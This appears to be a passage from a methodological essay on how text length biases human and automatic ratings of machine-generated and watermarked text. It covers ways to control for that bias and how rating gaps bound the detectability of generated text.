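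If raters disliked long sentences in general, they would have marked down both BERT's and Wikipedia's. The result fits either a steady flaw rate that is high for BERT and close to zero for Wikipedia, or machine text that gets worse with length. BERT didn't write from left to right, so its errors can't have built up in quite the way Pang and He describe. But some flaws arise only when two parts of a text, each fine alone, contradict each other. The low-rated sentences included "The newspaper is published weekly and biannually" and one about a girl who grew up with three sisters and ten sisters. Such contradictions can increase faster than the number of words, because a text of 15 words contains 105 pairs of words that could clash and one of 40 words contains 780.

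Short excerpts hide problems with long-range coherence. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), nine raters compared 35-word openings taken from much longer texts by 12 language models and from real text. According to the paper, this procedure captures fluency and grammar but is "naturally blind to long-range narrative coherence". Short texts get high scores partly because they contain little that has to be consistent.

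In watermark research, then, the cause of a length effect may differ between conditions. Altered text consists mostly of human words, which keep it from drifting, so its flaws probably accumulate at a fairly steady rate. Text generated by an older method may also drift as it gets longer. Real text has few problems of either kind, so a length effect there would be the best sign of a true bias toward shorter texts.

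### Whether raters dislike length itself

Linguists have collected many ratings of human-written sentences to test theories of grammar. They call these ratings acceptability judgments, but often ask people how natural a sentence sounds. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, took sentences of 8 to 25 words from a collection of British English and translated them into another language and back with Google Translate, which damaged them to varying degrees. Mechanical Turk workers rated the originals and the damaged versions using two options, four options or a slider.

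For each format, the researchers calculated the correlation between a sentence's length and its average rating. A correlation of −1 would mean that ratings fell in a perfectly straight line as sentences got longer, and 0 would mean no such trend.

| Sentences | Two options | Four options | Slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.24 |
| Translated via Norwegian | −0.08 | −0.13 | 0.03 |
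| Translated via Spanish | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| Translated via Chinese | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| Translated via Japanese | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.36 |
| All | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.13 |

The correlations between length and ratings are strongest for the sentences that were translated into Japanese and back. Lau and colleagues attribute this to machine translation being worse for long sentences. If so, the workers were right to rate those sentences lower. Lau and colleagues conclude that length has little influence on ratings of short to moderately long sentences.

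That conclusion was reasonable for their purposes, but a weak correlation can still be too large to ignore in a watermark study. The slope of a straight line through the ratings is

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of ratings / standard deviation of lengths)

For the 500 original sentences, the correlation between length and average rating on the four-option scale was −0.15, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If the average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the lengths one of 5 words (both plausible guesses), each extra word would lower the expected rating by 0.009 points, and 20 extra words would lower it by 0.18. Length would explain only about 2% of the variation in the original sentences' ratings, but a 20-word difference could produce a gap about as large as those that watermark researchers report between methods.

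Even this need not be a bias, since longer human sentences can also contain more mistakes and their structure is often harder to follow. However, the ratings may understate workers' dislike of length, because the researchers excluded anyone who gave too many of the original sentences a low rating. A worker who objected to long sentences would have been more likely to fail that test.

Later researchers have tended to treat the matter as settled. In *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) describe people as "largely robust" to sentence length, citing work by Lau's group. They predicted people's ratings of sentences from the probabilities a language model gives them. A long sentence always has a lower probability than its own opening words, so researchers usually divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens. Tjuatja and colleagues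 found that this overcorrects, and that predictions improve if short sentences get some of their advantage back. This could be because people like short sentences, but it could equally reflect how language models assign probabilities. The first words of a sentence are often the hardest to predict, which lowers the per-token average for short sentences.

Reading effort could lower the scores of long texts even if raters don't mind length. In *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (Lau, Armendariz and colleagues, 2020), Mechanical Turk workers rated 250 sentences from 1 to 4. One group saw each sentence alone. Another first read the three sentences that came before it in a Wikipedia article, and a third first read three sentences from an unrelated article. The last two groups had to identify the topic of those three sentences, so they couldn't skip them.

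The extra reading pulled ratings towards the middle of the scale. Good sentences lost 0.08 points on average and bad ones gained 0.45. This happened with unrelated sentences too, so the researchers attribute it mainly to mental effort. Raters who have more to process make more mistakes, and a mistake about a perfect sentence can only lower its score. Some of the change would have happened anyway, because sentences picked for extreme ratings usually get less extreme ones from new raters.

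If long texts tire or distract raters in the same way, the scores of those texts should also move towards the middle of the scale. Nearly all texts in a watermark study score near the top, so this shift would lower the scores of long texts and look like a preference for short ones. Bad texts would help tell the two explanations apart, because distracted raters would score a long, bad text higher than a short, bad one, whereas raters who dislike length would score it lower.

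### Automatic metrics and error-free text

The clearest test for length bias is to make a text longer without making it worse. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) did this with software that scores translations. Its results can't be carried over to crowdworkers, but its experiments separate two meanings of "longer" that rating studies tend to treat as one.

One experiment used professionally corrected translations from English into ten languages and treated them as error-free. Six metrics scored the first segment of each document (one or two sentences), then the first two segments together, and so on up to five. All six gave five segments a lower score than one segment in every language, even though adding error-free text should not change the score. The drops ranged from 1.5 to 13.5 points out of 100. In the human scoring system that the metrics imitate, a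 minor error lowers the score by 4 points, so the largest drop was equivalent to more than three minor errors.

For one of the metrics, MetricX-24, the team traced the cause to its training data. The metric was trained on human judgments of translations, and few of the long translations were free of errors. It therefore learned to predict errors in long texts and gave them lower scores even when they had none. Larger versions of the metric did no better, but the effect shrank when the team trained it to predict errors per unit of length. Human raters might develop a similar bias. Someone who has often found mistakes in long machine-written texts could start to rate such texts lower even without finding any.

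In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the content the same and changed only the wording. They had a language model rephrase translations, which gave them a shorter and a longer version of each. They kept 1,759 pairs that two professional translators had independently judged equal in quality, and counted how often each metric gave the shorter version the higher score:

| Metric | Translations from English | Translations into English |
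|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 8B as judge | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The first three metrics, which are models trained specifically to score translations, tended to score the shorter version higher. The other three are general language models instructed to find errors. Two of these were close to neutral, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the longer version higher nearly 60% of the time. A metric that penalises extra content can therefore still be neutral about wordiness, or even reward it.

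The translators' judgments are limited evidence of how length affects people's ratings. Both translators considered the shorter and longer versions equally good in 95% of the 1,851 pairs they saw, and only 92 pairs were rejected. However, the team had already used software to discard pairs that differed much in quality, and had asked specifically whether the two versions were equal. Professionals who check a translation for errors may also be less sensitive to length than crowdworkers who give a quick impression.

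Without such controls, a length effect is hard to interpret. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026) reports that longer paragraphs got lower CometKiwi scores (a correlation of −0.26) and lower fluency scores (−0.16). The paper treats length as something to correct for, but long literary paragraphs may also be harder to translate well.

### When people prefer the longer text

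When people choose the better of two answers to a question, they often pick the longer one. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) had workers in India compare answers from 30 language models to questions in ten Indian languages about health, money and local culture. Three workers judged each of 21,690 pairs. The workers slightly favoured the longer answer, and more so as the difference in length grew. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer, GPT-4, judging the same pairs, chose it about 60% of the time, and the workers chose it slightly more often. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words. Watts and colleagues suspect that some of the longest answers contained gibberish.

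The reversal probably occurred because the workers were answering a different question. An extra sentence can only lower a text's naturalness rating, but when workers choose between two answers about back pain, it may contain the advice that the reader needs.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested this idea with GPT-4 as the judge. They compared its normal answers with concise and detailed ones. The detailed answers won most often and the concise ones least often, as expected if the judge favours either length or information. They then pasted the same answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information, and this version lost to the single copy more often than it won. Long answers full of loosely related details also did badly.

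GPT-4 was therefore not favoring length itself, though people may weigh information differently. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose a long discussion of the considerations, while people preferred a much shorter answer.

Showing two texts side by side probably doesn't cause the reversal by itself. If workers had to choose the more natural of two texts, mistakes would still count against the longer one, and extra information would help it little. If a study asks which text is "better", some raters will take that to mean better written and others more useful, so length could help a text with some raters and hurt it with others.

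### How large the bias might be

None of this shows how many points crowdworkers take off a text for length alone. The size of the slope in the 2021 study is unknown, and mistakes could account for all of it. With a flaw rate of 1% per word, ratings would fall by about 0.008 points per word between 15 and 40 words even if crowdworkers had no bias against length.

The studies of human-written sentences suggest that the bias is small, but they don't show that it is zero. Yamakoshi and colleagues used only 149 Wikipedia sentences across three lengths, so they could have missed a difference of a few points on their 100-point scale. Five points on that scale correspond to 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

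The sentences were also short, and a bias too small to notice in sentences could matter in paragraphs. A slope of −0.002 points per word would lower a text's rating by 0.05 points for 25 extra words and by 0.3 points for 150. But the slope may not stay the same in longer texts. Raters might stop caring about length after the first few lines, or lose patience only after a whole paragraph.

Researchers could measure the bias directly by asking crowdworkers to rate short and long versions of the same texts, after editors had confirmed that both were equally well written. They would need about 1,000 independent ratings of each version to detect a difference of 0.1 points, if the scores varied as much as those of the real texts in the 2021 study. Yamakoshi and colleagues had about 1,100 ratings of Wikipedia sentences for all three lengths together, if those sentences got the average number of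 ratings.

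## Ways to keep length from distorting the comparison

The size of any length bias is unknown, so researchers either make the texts in all conditions about equally long before anyone rates them (length matching) or estimate the effect of length from the ratings and subtract it. All of these methods can change something besides length.

### Selecting texts of similar length

A researcher with a large stock of real texts can select those about as long as the generated ones. This leaves every text as written, but the selected texts may not be typical of their source.

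*Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) compares professional fact-checks of claims about COVID-19 with articles that three language models wrote about the same claims. The 1,498 human articles averaged 765 words. The team asked the models for around 800 words, but their articles averaged only 335. So for the part of the study with human readers, the team kept only human articles of 250 to 400 words, which left 167 pairs. In the rated subset, the human articles averaged 351 words and the machine-written ones 334.

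The 99 participants compared five pairs each, without knowing that software had written any of the articles. They preferred the machine's article in about 62% of comparisons, whether judging clarity, necessary information or persuasiveness. A difference of 17 words is unlikely to explain such a strong preference. However, the selected human articles were only 11% of the total and less than half as long as the average human article. A typical human article has room for more evidence, so it might have done better on necessary information. It might also have done worse on clarity, since some participants found even the short human articles scattered or full of needless detail.

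When people compare two answers, researchers can choose a reference answer of similar length to the one being tested. When Hu and colleagues did this with GPT-4, the share of comparisons in which people preferred its concise answers rose from 10.8% with the usual references to 29.6% with references of similar length. For its detailed answers, the preference rate fell from 61.6% to 56.0%. The gap between the two styles shrank by about half, although some of this may be because the shorter references also contained less information.

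### Cutting texts to one length

Truncating texts is common in tests of classifiers. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026), the researchers dropped most human documents under 200 words, asked the models to aim for a given word count, and then cut the longer text of each pair to the same number of tokens as the shorter one.

In a rating study, trimming the longer text of each pair to the length of the shorter one would introduce a new bias. The trimmed text may break off mid-sentence, and a crowdworker could reasonably mark it down for that. If one condition usually has the longer texts, it gets most of the broken endings. Cutting at the end of a sentence avoids this but leaves the lengths slightly unequal.

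Even a cleanly cut text may be worse than one planned for that length. *A Large-Scale Multi-Length Headline Corpus for Analyzing Length-Constrained Headline Generation Model Evaluation* (2019) compares generated headlines of 13 characters with the first 13 characters of headlines generated to be 26 characters long. The cut headlines shared fewer words with headlines that people had written for the shorter length. Word overlap is an automatic score, but readers would plausibly agree with it, because a writer with little space puts the main point first.

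Cutting can also hide faults, because if a model's text gets worse as it goes on, the cut removes the worst part. An altered text that has lost its second half may no longer contain the whole hidden message, in which case raters are judging a text that nobody could use. Cutting is more suitable for studying length itself, as when Ippolito and colleagues tested how well people and software detect machine-generated text in excerpts of different lengths.

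*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) cuts all summaries to the length of the shortest one from any source, and calls this a "crude means" of control. It also notes that adding a new source would require recomputing the scores of all the others. This is a nuisance with software, but with crowdworkers it could mean paying for every rating again.

A milder version is to cut only the text that exceeds a limit. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) told 20 language models to write military planning briefs of at most 3,000 words and cut off anything beyond that. A language model then graded the briefs on their content. Without the limit, models that wrote more scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between length and score. With the limit, the correlation fell to 0.26, while the order of the models hardly changed. But the limit did not make briefs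 that were too short any longer, so the lengths still varied widely.

### Asking for a length and tuning the generator

It seems easier to have the model write texts of the right length in the first place, but models often miss the target. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, asked 26 models for texts of 16 to 8,192 words and scored how close they came. With d as the difference between the actual and the requested length, divided by the requested length, the score for an exact target is

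100 × e^(5d) if the text is too short

100 × e^(−2d) if the text is too long

A 90-word answer to a request for 100 words scores 61, and a 110-word answer scores 82. Of the 26 models, 23 averaged below 60, though most did reasonably well on short texts.

Newer models also miss exact targets. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. With the instruction "Answer using exactly N words", the models hit the target 49.5% of the time and were off by 0.7 words on average. With "Avoid using any number of words other than N", they hit it 28.9% of the time and were off by 3 words. An average error of 0.7 words hardly matters in a rating study, but 3 words is a lot for such short answers. Researchers should therefore use the same wording for every model and count the words afterwards. The MA-Bench models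 were given a limit of 3,000 words, but their average lengths ranged from 1,663 to 5,239.

Asking a model for a certain length can also change how good the text is. A model asked for 40 words may pad an answer that needs only 20, or leave out a step from one that needs 80. The ratings then reflect how well the model writes to a set length, which may differ from how well it normally writes.

Researchers can also train a model to keep to a requested length. Schenke and Baumann (2025) found in *Controlled Diversity* that this worked but could change the quality of the answers if the training texts came from another source. Training on the model's own answers avoided the problem. Software that only replaces words can't follow a request for length, so its users have to change other settings, as Ueoka and colleagues did when they used different message sizes for altered and generated texts.

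### A study that shortened one model's replies

In *EmPO*, Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to reply with empathy when people describe emotional experiences. Raters with a background in psychology or social work scored replies from 0 to 100 on four questions. The human replies averaged 65 characters and the trained model's 63, but the original model's averaged 152.

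The team expected raters to favour longer replies, especially when choosing between two, so they had them score one reply at a time. They report that this survey design could not fully remove the effect. They therefore also told the original model to write shorter messages and limited its output, which brought its average down to 75 characters. The table shows the standardised differences between the scores, where a positive number means that the model named first scored higher:

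| Question | Original vs trained | Shortened original vs trained | Original vs shortened original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the emotion | 0.38 | −0.04 | 0.39 |
| Suits the situation | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Sounds natural | 0.17 | −0.16 | 0.30 |
| Is engaging | 0.30 | −0.17 | 0.45 |

(The paper's own table has the signs in the middle column the other way round, but its text and the other two columns fit only the signs given here.)

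Without controlling for length, the original model beat the trained one on all four questions. With the control, the trained model was level or slightly ahead on three of them.

However, length bias may not be the only cause of the drop in the original model's scores. A reply of 75 characters has less room to show understanding than one of 152, and the instruction to be brief may have made the replies curt. The team also didn't mix the shortened replies into batches with other models' replies, so differences between raters may explain some of the drop.

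### Comparing within length bands

After the ratings have been collected, a researcher can still sort the texts into length bands, such as 20 to 29 and 30 to 39 words, compare the conditions within each band, and average the differences. This requires no assumption about how ratings change with length, but there must be enough texts from every condition in every band. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, warn that the results become unstable if one model nearly always writes more than the other, because some bands then contain very few texts.

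Grouping texts into length bands can reveal a problem that average lengths don't show. In this invented example, all the texts are equally good, and raters give each one 4.6 points, minus 0.01 for every word over 40.

| Condition | Lengths | Average length | Ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | all 40 words | 40 words | all 4.6 | 4.60 |
| Generated | half 10 words, half 70 words | 40 words | half 4.6, half 4.3 | 4.45 |

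Length alone produces a gap of 0.15 points between the ratings for these conditions, but a paper that reported only average lengths would make them look perfectly matched. Fitting a straight line to the generated texts wouldn't help, since the line would predict a rating of 4.45 for a generated text of 40 words. Sorting the texts into length bands would show that no generated text is about as long as any real one, so these ratings can't support a fair comparison. The researcher could have avoided the problem by pairing each generated text with a real text of the same length.

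### Adjusting by regression

The mixed model for ordered ratings described earlier has a term for length, so it can estimate how two conditions would compare if their texts were equally long. A simpler calculation with averages shows what this adjustment does.

Suppose real texts average 30 words and a rating of 4.50, while altered texts average 45 words and a rating of 4.26. The raw gap is 0.24. Suppose also that each extra word lowers the rating of a real text by 0.002 points and that of an altered text by 0.008. If both groups averaged 30 words, altered texts would get 4.26 + 15 × 0.008 = 4.38, and the gap would be 0.12. If both averaged 45 words, real texts would get 4.50 − 15 × 0.002 = 4.47, and the gap would be 0.21.

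So the adjusted gap depends on the text length at which the conditions are compared. The steeper slope for altered texts probably comes largely from odd word choices adding up, an effect the study is meant to measure. A researcher who wants to remove only the raters' dislike of length could use the slope of the real texts for both conditions, which gives an adjusted gap of 0.21. Even that may remove too much, because longer real texts can also have more mistakes.

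Researchers have used regression mostly for comparisons between summaries or between chatbot answers, where longer texts tend to do better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) uses the models that wrote two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths to predict which summary people prefer. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected preference for summaries of equal length. For ratings from 1 to 7, a linear regression estimated that adding 100 characters to one model's summaries, which averaged 141 characters and a rating of 4.11, would raise their rating by 0.63. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) uses a similar method and calls it imperfect, because the method assumes the regression correctly models how length affects people's preferences.

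Dubois and colleagues applied the idea to AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. They point out that a model affects the result directly, through what it writes, and indirectly, through how much it writes. Their regression aims to keep only the direct effect. Before the adjustment, one version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Afterwards, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The adjusted ranking of models also agreed more closely with a ranking based on human votes.

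The adjustment didn't fully remove the effect of requesting a different length. According to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's adjusted win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. Some of this variation may be a real difference in quality, since a model may write better at some lengths than at others.

Adjusting for length by regression can go badly wrong when the short texts are also the bad ones. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the reference and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the cut answers' losses to their length. Limiting how much it could attribute to length lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%. The same error could happen by accident in a rating study if a generator tends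 to stop early when it has written nonsense.

The method also needs long and short texts from every source. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a model whose answers grew by 1,883 characters on average after training. If the model wrote hardly any short answers, the regression could only extrapolate how they would have done. The paper suggests asking such a model for both shorter and longer answers, which would give the regression data across a wider range of lengths.

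### Reversing which answer is longer

If the better answer is nearly always the longer one, neither length bands nor regression can separate the effect of quality from the effect of length. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, labelled excellent, good and intermediate, and lawyers judged which of two answers was better. They chose the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time, but the higher-level answer was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons.

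The team sorted the comparisons by the difference in word count. Lawyers chose the higher-level answer 64.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest differences and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. A preference for the longer answer, by whatever margin, would have produced the same pattern, because the higher-level answer was nearly always longer, even in the quarter with the smallest differences.

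The team therefore reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent answer and had the model write the weaker one again, so that it was now longer by about as much as it had been shorter before. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new target was

2 × 1,500 − 1,000 = 2,000 words

They accepted the first complete answer that was within 5% of the target length and longer than the excellent one. After each miss, they adjusted the requested word count in proportion to the error and tried again, which is useful with models that miss length targets.

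Twelve lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the new weaker answers. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so lawyers now chose the weaker answer more often than not. To split this result, the team assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. With L for the part that goes with length and Q for the rest, in percentage points,

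70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Subtracting one equation from the other gives L = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3. Adding them gives Q = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0. At equal lengths, the excellent answer should therefore win 57.0% of the time, and about two-thirds of its original 20.3-point advantage was associated with length. The estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 5.7 to 20.5 for L and 0.7 to 13.2 for Q.

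Yang and colleagues warn that this does not isolate length bias. The longer answers may have contained more useful analysis, and writing them to a word count may have changed their quality in other ways. If the extra words improved the weaker answers, some of the 13.3 points reflect sound judgment by the lawyers. If the extra words were padding, they may have made the answers worse, in which case the lawyers' preference for length would be stronger than the estimate.

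A researcher could use the same idea in a naturalness study by making the altered texts longer than the real ones in half the material and shorter in the other half. The effect of length would then roughly cancel out in the averages, and the difference between the halves would show how large that effect was. As in JudgmentBench, this works only if changing a text's length doesn't also change how well it reads.

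### When matching removes something real

Whether to match lengths depends on why they differ. If generated texts are longer only because the researcher let the software run to 200 words, matching removes a distortion created by the study's setup. Matching also removes a distortion if the eventual users can choose any length.

Matching texts by length can hide a difference if one method writes longer texts because of how it works. Suppose two methods make mistakes at the same rate per word, but one needs 15 words for a task and the other needs 40. A study that matches them at 15 words will correctly find that they write equally well per word, but its ratings won't reflect the additional mistakes in the second method's usual texts.

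The COVID-19 study removed a real difference in length. Someone who looks up a professional fact-check will usually find an article much longer than those the participants read. The matched comparison is more useful to a researcher studying writing style than to a publisher deciding between human and machine-written articles, who would want to know how readers react to articles at their usual lengths.

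Matching texts by length can also remove part of what makes a text good. Yang and colleagues note that good legal work often has to cover unusual cases, which takes space. If a researcher limited every answer to the length of the weakest one, the strongest answers would lose some of what made them better.

When the method itself affects text length, it is best to collect ratings of both ordinary and length-matched texts. The ordinary texts show what readers will get, and the matched ones show how much of the difference remains at equal length. Researchers who can collect only one set should choose the one that fits their claim.

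### What a study should report

To check a length control, readers need the distribution of text lengths in each condition, such as the median, the range that contains the middle half of the texts, and the shortest and longest text. A statement that the lengths were similar is not enough. If raters compared texts in pairs, readers also need the length differences within pairs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give the average, shortest and longest brief for each model and say how many briefs they cut.

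The paper should also state the matching rule precisely enough for others to apply it, including the unit of length, the permitted difference and the number of texts excluded. "Human articles of 250 to 400 words" is a clear rule. If the researchers shortened texts, they should say whether they cut at the end of a sentence. If they generated texts repeatedly until one fitted, they should say how many they discarded. Discarding texts can change a method's average quality, especially if its failures tend to be unusually short or long.

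A paper should report next to the ratings any setting it changed to equalise the lengths, such as the wording of a request, the temperature, a token limit or the size of a hidden message. Otherwise, readers may assume that the ratings apply to the settings used elsewhere in the paper.

Finally, studies should report results both with and without the length control. If matching for length shrinks a gap from 0.2 points to 0.05, readers should see both numbers, since either could be the one they need. Sotolar and colleagues reported results both ways, so readers can see that their trained model lost to the original model at its usual length and roughly tied with the shortened version.

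## What ratings reveal about detection by people and by machines

Even a study that controls well for text length can find a gap between the ratings of real and generated texts. Someone could use that gap to pick out the generated texts, and a short formula shows how much it would help. The formula also limits what a researcher can conclude from finding no gap.

### The best guess from one rating

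Suppose an observer has to guess whether a text is real or generated, with both equally likely, and sees only the text's rating. If the observer knows how often each kind of text gets each score, the best strategy is to guess the kind that gets that score more often.

Let rₖ be the share of real texts that get the score k, and gₖ the share of generated texts that do. Half the texts are real, so the chance of meeting a real text with the score k is rₖ/2, and the chance of meeting a generated one is gₖ/2. By naming the commoner kind, the observer is right with the larger of these two probabilities. Adding up all five scores gives

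chance of a right guess = ½ × (sum of the larger of rₖ and gₖ)

The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them. The shares for each kind of text add up to 1, so the formula becomes

chance of a right guess = ½ × (1 + TV)

TV = ½ × (sum of the differences between rₖ and gₖ, ignoring minus signs)

TV stands for total variation distance. It is 0 if both kinds of text get every score equally often, and 1 if they have no score in common. Here is an invented example:

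| Score | Real texts | Generated texts | Difference | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 1 point | generated |
| 2 | 3% | 5% | 2 points | generated |
| 3 | 5% | 10% | 5 points | generated |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 5 points | generated |
| 5 | 70% | 57% | 13 points | real |

Real texts average 4.53 and generated texts 4.28. The differences between their shares of each rating add up to 26 percentage points, so the total variation distance is half that, 0.13, and the best guessing rule is right 56.5% of the time. That rule is to guess "real" for every 5 and "generated" for any other rating. It is right for 70% of the real texts and 43% of the generated ones, which averages 56.5%.

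The gap of 0.25 points is slightly larger than the one Ueoka and colleagues found between real and altered texts, but guessing a text's origin from its rating is only 6.5 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss. Most texts of both kinds get a 5, so a single rating is weak evidence of where a text came from.

A reader can work out a minimum for TV even if a paper gives only averages. Turning one set of ratings into the other requires changing a share of them equal to TV, and no rating can move by more than 4 points, so the gap between the averages is at most 4 × TV. If the 2021 averages, which differ by 0.22, were exact, TV would be at least 0.055 and the best guess would be right at least 52.75% of the time.

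Average ratings don't set a useful upper limit on how accurately an observer could detect machine-generated text. In the earlier comparison, one set of ratings was all 4s and the other was half 3s and half 5s. The averages were equal, but an observer who knew the two patterns could always tell from a single rating which set it came from.

Chance also creates apparent differences. Even if machine-generated texts had the same true rating distribution as the real texts in the table, two samples of 100 ratings would differ by a TV of about 0.08 on average, and two samples of 1,000 by about 0.025. A researcher can avoid this error by choosing the guessing rule from one half of the ratings and measuring its accuracy on the other half.

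### Why texts can differ more than their ratings

An observer who has the text itself can do at least as well as one who has only the rating. The first could always show the text to a rater, throw the text away and guess from the score. So

TV of the ratings ≤ TV of the texts

The TV of the texts has the same definition, except that the sum runs over every possible text instead of five scores. To see why the inequality holds, let p(k | t) be the chance that text t gets the score k. Then

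rₖ − gₖ = sum over all texts of p(k | t) × (r(t) − g(t))

where r(t) and g(t) are the chances that a person and the generator write exactly that text. Some texts are commoner among real writing and others among generated writing. When both sorts get the same score, their differences partly cancel, which can make the total smaller but never larger. This is a case of what information theorists call the data-processing inequality.

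A true difference in ratings therefore proves that the texts are detectable to at least that extent, but equal ratings don't prove that they are undetectable. Imagine that people write each of 1,000 good sentences equally often, while a generator always writes the same one of them. A rater who sees that sentence once has no reason to mark it down, so the TV of the ratings is 0. The TV of the texts is 0.999, and an observer who knows which sentence the generator writes is right 99.95% of the time. Hashimoto and colleagues use a similar example to explain why human judges can't notice what a model never writes.

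The inequality requires that ratings depend only on the text. If raters see labels, or if a stricter group scores one condition, identical texts can get different ratings.

Careless raters make the bound weaker. If their scores follow the same distribution for both kinds of text, they shrink TV by the same factor as they shrink the gap between average ratings. With 40% careless ratings, the 0.13 in the example becomes 0.078, and the best guess is right only about 54% of the time. Averaging several people's ratings of the same text makes the bound stronger, because individual errors partly cancel. But even the average of a thousand ratings can't separate the two kinds of text better than the best possible detector working from the texts themselves.

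Direct guesses about authorship also give a minimum for the TV between generated and real texts. If someone flags a share h of the generated texts and wrongly flags a share f of the real ones, the TV is at least h − f. For the inexperienced readers in the study by Russell and colleagues, this minimum is about 0.05 (57% minus 52%). For the frequent users of language models, who read the same articles, it is 0.89 (93% minus 4%). The generated and real articles were therefore very different, and the first group's low figure reflects how little those readers noticed.

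### Many texts from one source

Someone who suspects an account or a website can usually read more than one of its texts. Suppose that all its texts are real or all are generated, and that raters score them as in the table above. Each score then changes the odds. A 5 multiplies the odds that a person wrote the texts by 0.70/0.57, or about 1.23, while a 3 halves them, because generated texts get 3s twice as often. After multiplying these factors together, the observer picks the likelier source. If the scores are independent, the chance of being right is roughly:

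| Number of rated texts | Right guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56.5% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 25 | 77% |
| 50 | 85% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 200 | 98% |

So a difference that hardly helps with one text nearly settles the matter for an account with 200.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) argues that detection can remain possible as machine text approaches human text if the detector has enough texts, contrary to researchers who had concluded that it becomes impossible. If the total variation distance (TV) between single human and machine texts is 0.1, even the best detector ranks a random generated text as more suspicious than a random real one only about 60% of the time. But the TV between collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of texts grows, unless the model writes every possible text exactly as often as people do. The paper derives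 that the number of texts required grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single texts, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the number.

That rule is too pessimistic when the only differences are rare giveaways. If 1 in 20 of a method's texts contains a blunder that no person would make, and the rest are just like human ones, TV is 0.05. An observer who guesses "generated" after the first blunder and "human" if there is none needs 45 texts to be right 95% of the time. TV is also 0.05 if a method makes no such blunders but 65% of its texts get a 5, compared with 70% of real ones, and all the others get a 4. In that case the observer needs about 950 texts. Human writing with a few words replaced may be closer to the first case, since most of the texts read well and a few are absurd. In practice few blunders are conclusive, because people also make some of them, such as typing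 the same word twice.

The calculations assume that each text adds new evidence, but ten posts about the same recipe would add less than ten on different subjects. The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) still recommends joining short posts by one author before testing them, because this improves detection even if the combined text makes no sense.

### GPT-2 text, trained students and a classifier

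A longer text also contains more evidence than a short one. Ippolito and colleagues studied this with GPT-2 and compared three ways of choosing each token: drawing from all tokens according to GPT-2's probabilities, drawing only from the 40 most likely, and drawing from all but the least likely tokens, which together made up the last 4% of the probability.

For each method, they trained a BERT-based classifier on about 250,000 generated excerpts and as many real ones. The real excerpts came from the same kinds of web pages as GPT-2's training data, for the same reason that Ueoka and colleagues took theirs from the web. The generated excerpts began with one word from a real text, because otherwise the opening word was a clue that the text was generated.

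Human raters first saw 16 tokens and chose from four answers, from "definitely" human-written to "definitely" machine-generated. The visible part then doubled in length and they answered again, until they had seen all 192 tokens. Mechanical Turk workers were right only about half the time even at the end. Ippolito and colleagues therefore turned to university students, who worked through ten examples as a group beforehand. At full length, the results were:

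| How the software chose each token | Trained students | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| From the 40 likeliest | 64% | 88% |
| Without the unlikeliest 4% | 77% | 81% |
| From all tokens | 71% | 79% |

The students made only about 80 judgments of generated text for each method, so the difference between 71% and 77% may be due to chance. But the text they found hardest to detect was the easiest for the classifier. It overused common words so much that even a simple classifier that counted words and ignored their order was right 79% of the time, compared with about 60% on the other two kinds.

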